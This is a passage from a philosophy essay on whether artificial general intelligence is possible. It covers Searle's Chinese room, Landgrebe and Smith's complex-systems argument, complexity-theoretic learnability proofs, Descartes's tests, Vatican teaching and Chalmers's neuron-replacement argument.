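The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scrap paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He adds that the only reason to believe the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

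This response isn't conclusive. Suppose Searle memorised a chess program as rules for manipulating numbers, without knowing they had anything to do with chess. His outputs could beat a grandmaster, and the system he was running would be good at chess, even though he might sincerely say he had never played. So a system inside a person can have an ability that the person is unaware of. Searle could accept this about abilities and deny it about understanding, but he would need a reason other than his own ignorance of Chinese.

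The example may also mislead about scale. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. Doing one operation a second without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Intuitions about what such a process could amount to are hard to trust. Searle would say, correctly, that speed is irrelevant to the logic of his argument, but much of the argument's persuasive force comes from picturing a man with a book.

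According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because nothing connects its symbols to the world. If the computer were in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbol for hamburgers could help it find and pick up hamburgers. Searle responds that the reply concedes manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. Supporters of the reply can again say that the understanding would belong to the robot rather than to Searle, so adding a camera and limbs doesn't resolve the disagreement over the systems reply.

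Searle also considers a program that imitates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes and has a man open and close the valves according to a book of instructions. He says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, and that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

The reply closest to the Nature commentary is that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as a person does, we should treat it the same way. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. But he thinks we would stop doing so once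 we learned that it was only following a formal program.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, applies similar reasoning to language models. He writes that nobody fully understands how human minds work, but that engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text, and this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. In his view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. This test is too strict, because an ape would not become less intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything it does by the activity of its neurons. Also, prediction was the goal of the training, and one can know that goal without knowing which processes inside the trained model achieve it.

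Searle holds that the brain is a machine and that it thinks, so he is not a dualist. He also holds that an artificial brain with the same causal powers would think. He leaves open whether some other chemistry could produce thought, as one might ask whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Block and Searle argue about different things. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. Searle is concerned with understanding, or knowing what words mean. He connects it with intentionality, the property of being *about* something, as a thought can be about a hamburger. Consciousness is having experiences, such as tasting the hamburger.

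The lookup table shows that sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, and the Chinese room, if the argument works, shows that running a program doesn't guarantee understanding. Neither argument shows that a machine can't be conscious. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Searle's paper when they set subjective experience aside as impossible to test, but his example is about understanding, since the man in the room has experiences throughout and still doesn't understand Chinese.

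Researchers also use "understanding" less strictly than Searle. Huili Chen (not the Chen of the commentary), Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he reads French less well than English and German less well than French, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

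Suppose that a language model does as well as an educated adult on every cognitive task that anyone can set it through a keyboard. A behaviourist, a functionalist and a follower of Searle could agree about all its results and still give different verdicts:

| | Is it intelligent? | Does it understand? | Facts needed about its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | Yes, if it would do as well on tasks nobody has set | Yes, in the same sense | None |
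| Functionalist | Yes, if its inner states are organised in the right way | Yes, on the same condition, perhaps with links to the world as well | Whether it has states that work as beliefs and goals do, each contributing to many different answers |
| Follower of Searle | Only if intelligence means performance | Not because of its program | Whether its hardware has the brain's power to produce understanding |

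All three could call the model AGI in Gubrud's sense, which doesn't require a mind. If AGI has to understand, the behaviourist would still say yes, the follower of Searle would say no, and the functionalist would have to wait for research on the model's internals. That research wouldn't change the Searle follower's answer, because it describes the program the model has learned, and Searle holds that no program is enough for understanding. His follower would need to know which physical processes in the brain produce understanding, which Searle leaves for scientists to discover.

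## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that minds are physical but no computer can match them

Searle believed that brains cause minds and programs don't, but he allowed that a computer might behave just like a person. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny even that. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, they argue that no computer will ever match human intelligence. They also believe that the mind is entirely physical, so physicalism alone does not settle whether AGI is possible.

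Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, a comparison that Rapaport (2023) disputes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The term "perpetual motion machine" is clear, and the laws of physics, rather than our choice of words, rule out any such machine. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the category of AGI is also empty but not arbitrary. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls their argument perhaps the strongest ever made against strong AI.

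### The argument from complex systems

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. People can model such systems mathematically only in part, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can run only algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
4. The only way to give a machine human-level intelligence is to emulate the system that has it.
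5. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

A model, in this sense, is a set of equations or rules that predicts what something will do. To emulate a thing is to imitate its behaviour using something else. A system can be complicated without being "complex" in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. They call a computer chip a logic system because engineers can predict what it will do, even though it has billions of parts.

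A hurricane is a complex system. Simon (2023), reviewing the book in *Dialectica*, lists seven features that it attributes to such systems. Their parts and boundaries change, the parts interact differently depending on their roles, and all four fundamental physical forces are involved. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, small differences can have large effects, and averages are a poor guide to its course. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines do not understand* (2023) gives a weather forecast as an example of partial emulation, and they think a computer can at most partially emulate a mind.

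The second premise needs the most support. Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, just as it is impossible to write a program that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that result in 1936, but Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They argue that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that a new type would be a greater discovery than calculus. They also say that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such a discovery. These are reasons for pessimism, but nobody in the Stone Age foresaw calculus, so a discovery can be possible even if nobody foresees it.

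Landgrebe and Smith defended the book in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They still call AGI mathematically impossible, but add that they don't regard a complex system's behaviour as uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting conditions. They claim only that nobody can find these out. That may be true, but it is a forecast about research rather than a theorem.

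### Water molecules and gamblers

The essay's mathematical argument centres on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, each molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough gives the same distribution as a snapshot of them all.

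Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average wealth is about $13,150, because a few of them become extremely rich. Someone who wins exactly half the rounds ends up with 52 cents, and about six players in seven lose money.

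A machine-learning model's past success is a guide to its future success only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic and so keeps producing data from new distributions, which no training set can cover.

But a process can be non-ergodic without its rules changing. The gamble is an example, and anyone can calculate its results. Or suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. This is non-ergodic too, because the share of heads in one long run approaches either 90 or 10 per cent, while the average across many runs is 50 per cent. A learner could still tell after a few tosses which coin it was. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such simple examples don't generalise to real complex systems. In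 that case, their argument depends on rules that change in ways that can't be predicted from the past, and people have trouble with those too.

### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

If the brain is physical, perhaps a powerful enough computer could simulate it particle by particle. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) raises this objection by citing the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The older Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could.

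Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture. They are right. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't imply the principle, because nature might contain processes that no procedure can reproduce. But their essay doesn't identify such a process in the brain.

Their better answer is that the simulation would require the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody could measure all that. This is a convincing objection to building AGI by copying a brain atom by atom. But it leaves open that a computer with the right program would behave as intelligently as a brain, in which case the difficulty would be finding the program.

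Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and would not predict an open environment. But the original brain can't predict one either, and they still count it as intelligent.

Another objection comes from the theory of neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and his colleagues, proved universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. So if intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, from situations to responses, some network can closely approximate it.

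Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems don't show that training would ever find this network. Block's lookup table is also possible in principle, though nobody could build it. They also reply that human behaviour may not be a stable function at all. This reply is weaker, because a person's history can be part of the input. Someone who answers "How are you?" differently after a bereavement may be applying the same function to a different history.

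### Flying without feathers

The fourth premise, that a machine must emulate the human system, is probably the weakest. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people still don't understand feathers but can fly. Rapaport thinks AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith think that the whole system is necessary for intelligence, since even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs a person's thinking. This shows that a brain needs its parts to work properly, but not that intelligence requires a brain. A bird can't fly if it loses its flight feathers, yet aeroplanes fly without feathers.

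Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same type. Suppose a simulation of a hurricane starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every hour. After 20 hours the error will be as large as the quantity being simulated, so the simulation will be useless for predicting where the real storm lands, but the simulated storm can still be a realistic hurricane. Similarly, an AGI doesn't have to predict what one particular person would say next, as long as it says something a competent person might.

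Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. The best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If using those models counts as coping with a hurricane, then imperfect models are enough, and if coping requires more than that, people don't do it either.

The third premise is also ambiguous. Every program is mathematical, but it doesn't have to be a model of whatever it deals with. A thermostat that follows the rule "turn on the heating below 19 degrees" can keep a house warm without modelling the weather. A machine might likewise respond well to people without containing a full model of a person.

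Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that only a system that is itself complex can be intelligent. Simon replies that some artificial systems already seem complex by Landgrebe and Smith's criteria. For example, a neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and their final values can depend on their initial ones.

### What Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Rapaport notices that the book also comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model reliably. On these definitions, intelligence is the ability to handle what models can't capture, and a computer has only models, so AGI looks impossible by definition, whatever an examination of actual machines might show.

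The phrase "without any preparation" also overstates what people can do. A surgeon who handles an unexpected bleed well has had years of training and a childhood of experience, and evolution shaped the surgeon's ancestors over millions of years. If none of this counts as preparation, it is hard to see why a machine's training should.

Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI has also changed over time, so a machine could meet one version and fail another. In their 2019 paper *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they treated fluent conversation as necessary for AGI. They rejected a broader definition, achieving complex goals in complex environments, because a worm with 302 neurons would satisfy it. According to Astral Codex Ten, their book also counts as AGI any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. By that standard, a machine's results would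 be enough, however it achieved them. The book's 2025 second edition adds practical intelligence, which operates below the level of consciousness and for which they think nobody could ever collect training data.

### Benchmarks and the Riemann hypothesis

Landgrebe and Smith don't accept rising test scores as evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored close to 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test that included private code, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent, although Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems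 were also harder.

They describe similar problems elsewhere. Some models could guess the text of hidden wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, which suggests that they had seen the questions before. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular website where users vote for the better of two replies, then published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

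This is a reasonable case against trusting any single score, but the flaws can lower scores as well as raise them. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while some of the faulty programming tests made models look worse by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

An unsolved problem avoids most of these difficulties, because a model has no solution to memorise. On 20 November 2026, six weeks after the date on the essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities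 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has strict rules and is therefore a logic system, unlike a conversation or a street. That would defend their claim about general intelligence, since a machine could prove theorems and still be unable to calm an angry customer, but it wouldn't defend the premise about emulation. Discovering proofs is one of the most admired things human brains do, and Claude helped to do it without anyone modeling a mathematician's brain.

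### Which predictions can be scored

Landgrebe and Smith made their clearest predictions in 2019, when they described three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly. They argued that no known type of model suits dialogue, that no collection of data could cover its variety, and that much of what people mean is never said aloud. They noted that GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly on one test.

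In 2020, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's announcement *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) responds that this will not happen by 2025 or ever.

| Prediction | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines won't converse convincingly, and most people will soon notice | 2019 | Wrong for short typed chats: judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human |
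| Vastly more training data won't change this | 2019 | Wrong to the same extent |
| AI won't surpass human intelligence by 2025 | 2022 | Right by most definitions |
| Machines won't cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data | 2026 | Wrong as worded: models answer questions that nobody has put in those words before |
| No machine will ever have AGI | 2022 | A machine could refute it, but nobody can confirm it |

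Landgrebe and Smith could still say that they meant conversation in its full generality, including long relationships and unspoken context, which short chats don't test. Their full 2026 prediction is that machines will fail tests that use non-ergodic data, are constantly renewed and are hard to train for. Researchers could run such tests, but they would have to agree beforehand on which data count as non-ergodic, and to give the same tests to people.

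The case of driverless cars is harder to judge. Landgrebe and Smith demand "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which no car has. Rapaport answers that driverless cars should be compared with human drivers, who have no such proof either. He accepts that driverless cars might have new kinds of accident, and would ask only whether there were fewer serious ones overall.

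### Dr Ingenia's problem

One can also accept computationalism and still doubt that training could produce AGI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that some program could reproduce human thinking, but argue that no practical method could learn such a program from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. For example, if half the possible behaviours are human-like, choosing one 51 per cent of the time is enough. The learning method doesn't have to work every time.

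The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be hard:

1. Someone provides a source of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work grows unmanageably fast as the questions get longer.
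3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and train a program on them.
4. She could then test the program on new questions. If it clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, almost certainly none would.
5. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method exists.

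The result depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption, similar to P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' informal argument and their proof. The argument is about data that describe human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any distribution that a fast program can sample from. They proved that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but they didn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones to learn.

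Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels". The same proof would then show that computers can't learn to recognise the objects in a well-known collection of photographs, which they learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real tasks have structure, and a method can be good at using that structure even though the no-free-lunch theorem implies that it must be bad at other tasks.

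One could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. A person might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this isn't a natural or interesting thing to learn. Other people can't predict the messages either, so a machine that failed to predict them would not fall short of human ability.

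Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that the hardness of a general problem is little evidence about a particular case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar argument about mathematics, that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is. It concedes that a machine's solution to a famous open question would cast doubt on the argument's relevance, but says none was known at the time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now such a case, although finding proofs in general is as hard as it was.

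Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This doesn't follow, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and evolution had to succeed only once, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it in. Ingenia must also learn from records of human behaviour, which evolution didn't do. But for a physicalist, the argument does show that an unguided physical process can produce general intelligence without first having a mathematical model of it.

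## Dualists who rule out general AI and dualists who allow it

Guerzhoy's argument from evolution assumes that physical processes alone produced human intelligence, which many dualists deny. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes held that the bodies of animals and people are machines, but that human reason is not and God has to create it separately.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he thought people could always recognize a machine in human shape, because it would fail one of two tests.

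One test is language. A machine might say words on cue, for example by asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. But it couldn't rearrange its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test is breadth of action. Descartes grants that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but expects it to fail at others. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

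1. The parts of a machine need "a particular arrangement for each particular action".
2. Life presents too many different occasions for any machine to contain an arrangement for each.
3. People can act sensibly on all of them, because reason is a "universal instrument".
4. So reason is not an arrangement of parts.

Descartes observes that a clock keeps time more accurately than any person, but he doesn't conclude that the clock is intelligent. This is an early version of the distinction between narrow and general AI. Deep Blue's chess is a modern example of narrow ability.

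If Descartes is right, general intelligence is about as real a category as gold, and AGI is a clear category that no machine belongs to. He believed that every human being has the whole of reason and that animals have none, which would leave no borderline cases. A single cause, the rational soul, would explain why conversation and versatile action occur together.

Descartes says only that a machine able to act in all the circumstances of life is "morally impossible". In his day that meant practically impossible rather than contradictory, so a machine could prove him wrong.

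### What happens when machines pass

Descartes's first premise, that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action, came into doubt within a few years. In 1642 Blaise Pascal began building a calculator with numbered wheels and a mechanism for carrying. Seven such wheels can add any two numbers below a million, a trillion possible pairs, without a separate arrangement for each pair. Descartes could have answered that adding is a single kind of action. But Turing's universal machine of 1936 can carry out any algorithm without being rebuilt, and a modern language model uses one fixed set of parameters to translate, write programs and hold conversations. Block's lookup table, which has a separate entry for every conversation, is the sort of machine Descartes had in mind. He was right that nobody could build one big enough, but wrong to think that every machine must work that way.

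It is less clear whether any machine has passed both tests. Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in short typed chats, which is more than Descartes expected of any machine. His second test covers all the circumstances of life, including cooking, carpentry and comforting a child, so doing well in typed chats is not enough to pass it. But he predicted that machines would fail because he thought each action needs its own arrangement of parts. That reason no longer holds, so a machine's failure at carpentry might only mean that engineers have more work to do.

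If a machine eventually passes, a dualist can admit that the first premise was false and give up the argument. That wouldn't refute dualism, since Descartes had other arguments for it. In the *Meditations*, for example, he argues that the mind can't be the body because he can clearly conceive of one without the other.

A dualist can instead say that the machine behaves as if it had reason but doesn't have it. Descartes left some room for this. His tests in the *Discourse* were supposed to reveal that machines don't act "from knowledge", so failing them shows that a machine lacks reason, but he doesn't say there that passing would show it has reason. However, in a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. Speech was also his reason for crediting other people with minds and denying them to animals. A dualist who doesn't accept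 speech as a sign of thought in machines therefore needs some other reason to accept it in people.

This move also changes the role of reason, which Descartes needed to explain how people cope with so many different situations. If an arrangement of parts can explain that ability in a machine, then reason is no longer the only possible cause of versatility. The word "reason" instead names an inner understanding that some versatile things have and others lack. A dualist can still say that human versatility comes from a soul and machine versatility from circuits, but then the two are different things with one name, like jadeite and nephrite, which are both called jade.

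### Intelligence as a faculty of the whole person

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval. Its approach owes more to Thomas Aquinas than to Descartes. The Vatican describes AGI as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It denies that performing these tasks would make the system intelligent in the sense that people are, but it doesn't argue that such a system is impossible.

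Descartes treated the soul and the body as two things that God joins together. The Vatican instead quotes the Catechism's teaching that in a human being spirit and matter form "a single nature". The same paragraph of the Catechism calls the soul the "form" of the body, an idea Aquinas took from Aristotle. A thing's form makes its matter the kind of thing it is, roughly as the shape cut into a piece of brass makes it a key. The soul is more than a shape, because it makes certain matter a living human being with the powers human beings have.

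On this view, asking where in the body the soul sits is like asking where in a key its shape is. But the comparison is limited, because the Vatican also teaches that intellect and free will belong to the soul, through which people transcend the material world. The view is therefore a kind of dualism in the broad sense, though many followers of Aquinas dislike the label.

The Vatican then distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". In AI research, it means producing appropriate responses by any method. In people, it is a faculty that belongs to the whole person and is bound up with the body, relationships, moral judgment and a desire for truth. A person keeps a faculty even when not using it, as a mathematician keeps her ability while asleep. The Vatican regards the capacity for understanding as part of human nature, whether someone uses it well or badly. So we can't infer from a test that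 a person who fails lacks intelligence or that a machine that passes has it.

The Vatican calls the AI researchers' meaning "functional" and traces it to a "functionalist perspective". Its main example is the Turing test, which would not satisfy a functionalist in the philosophers' sense, so philosophers would call much of this behaviourism.

The Vatican concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think", and adds that people should see AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. But something can be both, just as factory-made vitamin C is a product of chemistry and is still vitamin C. The Vatican's conclusion therefore has to rest on its account of the soul and the person, not on the fact that people made AI.

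Some of the Vatican's claims depend on what machines can do, and others don't:

| Claim | Could a test result change it? |
|---|---|
| AI can't currently replicate moral discernment | Possibly, if discernment means reaching good moral judgments |
| AI lacks a body and learns from data, not from lived experience | In part, since engineers could build a robot that learns by living among people |
| AI can perform tasks but can't think | No |
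| A future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would still be merely functional | No, because the claim already assumes that the AGI succeeds |
| A person's worth doesn't depend on ability | No, because it is a moral claim |

No score, conversation or discovery could change the bottom three views. That doesn't make them false, since people hold many reasonable beliefs, especially moral ones, that no experiment could overturn. But nobody can use these views to predict what a machine will fail to do, and a machine's successes aren't evidence against the Vatican's view.

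The middle claim also raises the question of how much the argument depends on the body. The Vatican stresses that people learn from illness, reconciliation and sunsets, and AI doesn't. Suppose someone built a robot with senses, raised it in a family for twenty years and found that it gave wise advice. If the obstacle were the lack of a body and a history, this robot would have overcome much of it. Yet the claim about a future AGI makes no exception for robots, so the decisive obstacle seems to be that a robot has no rational soul.

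### Leo XIV on tools and persons

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, which has more authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That October he summarised some of its themes for a meeting at the Vatican, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and quoted a passage from the encyclical denying that AI systems have experiences, bodies, joy or pain, or know from the inside what love and friendship mean.

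This passage emphasizes experience, whereas the 2025 note emphasized thought. A dualist such as the philosopher David Chalmers could agree that a machine feels nothing and still call it highly intelligent. The Pope's conclusions are mainly practical. He opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because the humans responsible for harm could escape blame, leaving the people harmed to confront a faceless entity. He thinks the decisive question is what purpose AI should serve, not just what it can do.

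One can agree with the Pope without believing in souls. Gary Marcus attended the address and endorses all five of its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). In his own remarks earlier that day, he spoke as a cognitive scientist and described intelligence as a collection of components, such as verbal, mathematical and bodily abilities. He and the Pope can support the same rules on responsibility and weapons while disagreeing about what intelligence is.

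### Turing and the elephant's soul

Turing had considered a simpler religious argument in his 1950 paper. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

Turing didn't accept any of this, but he tried to answer it in its own terms. He thought the argument placed a serious limit on God's power. God can't make one equal to two, but surely he could give a soul to an elephant if he wished. We might expect him to do so only if the elephant also had a better brain, suited to a soul. The same could be true of a machine. Engineers who built a suitable one would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children.

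This argument works well against Descartes, who already believed that God joins souls to bodily machines and so can hardly object that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to receive one. It works less well against the Vatican, because if the soul is the form of a living body, it can't simply move into a finished computer. A follower of Aquinas could say that a computer is an assembly of parts, each with its own nature, and not one living thing. God could presumably turn the same materials into a living thing, but it would be a new creature and no longer a computer.

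Even against Descartes, Turing shows only that God *could* give a machine a soul, and he offers no way to find out whether God has done so. He was unimpressed by theological arguments, whichever side they supported, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible to refute Copernicus.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers is a dualist for secular reasons. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues that we can coherently imagine a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but with no experiences. If the physical facts determined everything, such a being would be as inconceivable as a square circle. He concludes that consciousness is a feature of the world beyond the physical ones, connected to them by laws of nature.

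He then asks what those laws might be, and proposes a principle he calls organisational invariance. According to this principle, two systems with the same detailed functional organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among their parts, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A silicon copy of a brain with the same organisation would therefore have the same experiences as the original.

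His main argument for this starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Imagine a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same organisation but no experiences.
2. Turn the original brain into the copy by replacing its neurons one at a time. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
3. The person is fully conscious at the start and, by assumption, not conscious at the end. So consciousness must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
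4. If it vanishes at once, a single neuron out of some 86 billion makes the difference between a rich inner life and none. That would be a very strange law of nature.
5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle the person looks at a bright red shirt and experiences only a dull pink. But he still says that the shirt looks bright red, and he believes it. He is attentive and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
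6. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he rejects the assumption. The silicon copy is conscious.

A second argument deals with the possibility that the copy has different experiences instead of none. Suppose a surgeon connects a silicon version of part of your brain alongside the original, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience of red to blue and back again. But since both circuits affect the rest of your brain in the same way, you would never notice the change. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the colours would stay the same.

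Searle imagined the gradual replacement differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one version, a patient slowly loses his sight while he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horrified thoughts would be new beliefs, though nothing in the organisation of his brain had changed to produce them.

That is a fair answer to Searle's story, but it doesn't help if the patient notices nothing. The surgeon chose chips that would preserve everything the patient says about his experiences, so he would go on reporting bright red whether he saw it or not, and his reports are no evidence that his experience survived. The argument assumes that a rational person can't be so badly wrong about his own experience, and anyone who thinks that silicon can't support consciousness will reject that assumption in this case. Some people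 are very wrong about what they see, such as patients blinded by brain damage who insist that they aren't blind. Chalmers can reply that these patients' reasoning is damaged, while the man with the chips reasons normally. The assumption is therefore plausible for people with ordinary brains, but all the evidence for it comes from them.

Even if Chalmers is right, the principle implies nothing about whether today's language models are conscious. It applies only to systems with the same organisation as a conscious one, and language models don't share a brain's organisation in nearly enough detail.

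### Chalmers on machine intelligence

Chalmers treats intelligence separately from consciousness. In his 2010 essay "The Singularity", he argues that machines will probably reach human-level intelligence and then far exceed it, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents them. One of his arguments is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be as intelligent as the original. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that people will be able to emulate the brain. Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so human designers should be able to produce it too.

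A dualist can call the brain a machine. In *The Conscious Mind*, for example, Chalmers assumes that every physical event has a physical explanation, including every movement of a speaker's lips. On his view, consciousness accompanies the brain's activity but isn't needed to explain what the brain does. A machine that reproduced that activity would therefore solve the same problems and hold the same conversations.

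For the 2010 argument, he also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. This sets aside Searle's and Block's objections, because a system that outperforms every scientist will change the world whether or not it understands anything. The measure is a stipulation rather than an account of what intelligence is, so a critic who thinks that real intelligence needs understanding can accept every prediction in the essay and still decline to call the system intelligent.

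### The premise that changes the verdict

So dualists can reach opposite conclusions about general AI:

| | What is non-physical? | Could a machine do every cognitive task? | Could it be intelligent as people are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes | The whole mind, including reason | No | No |
| Vatican | The soul, with its intellect and will | Left open | No |
| Chalmers | Conscious experience | Yes | Yes, if intelligence means behaviour |

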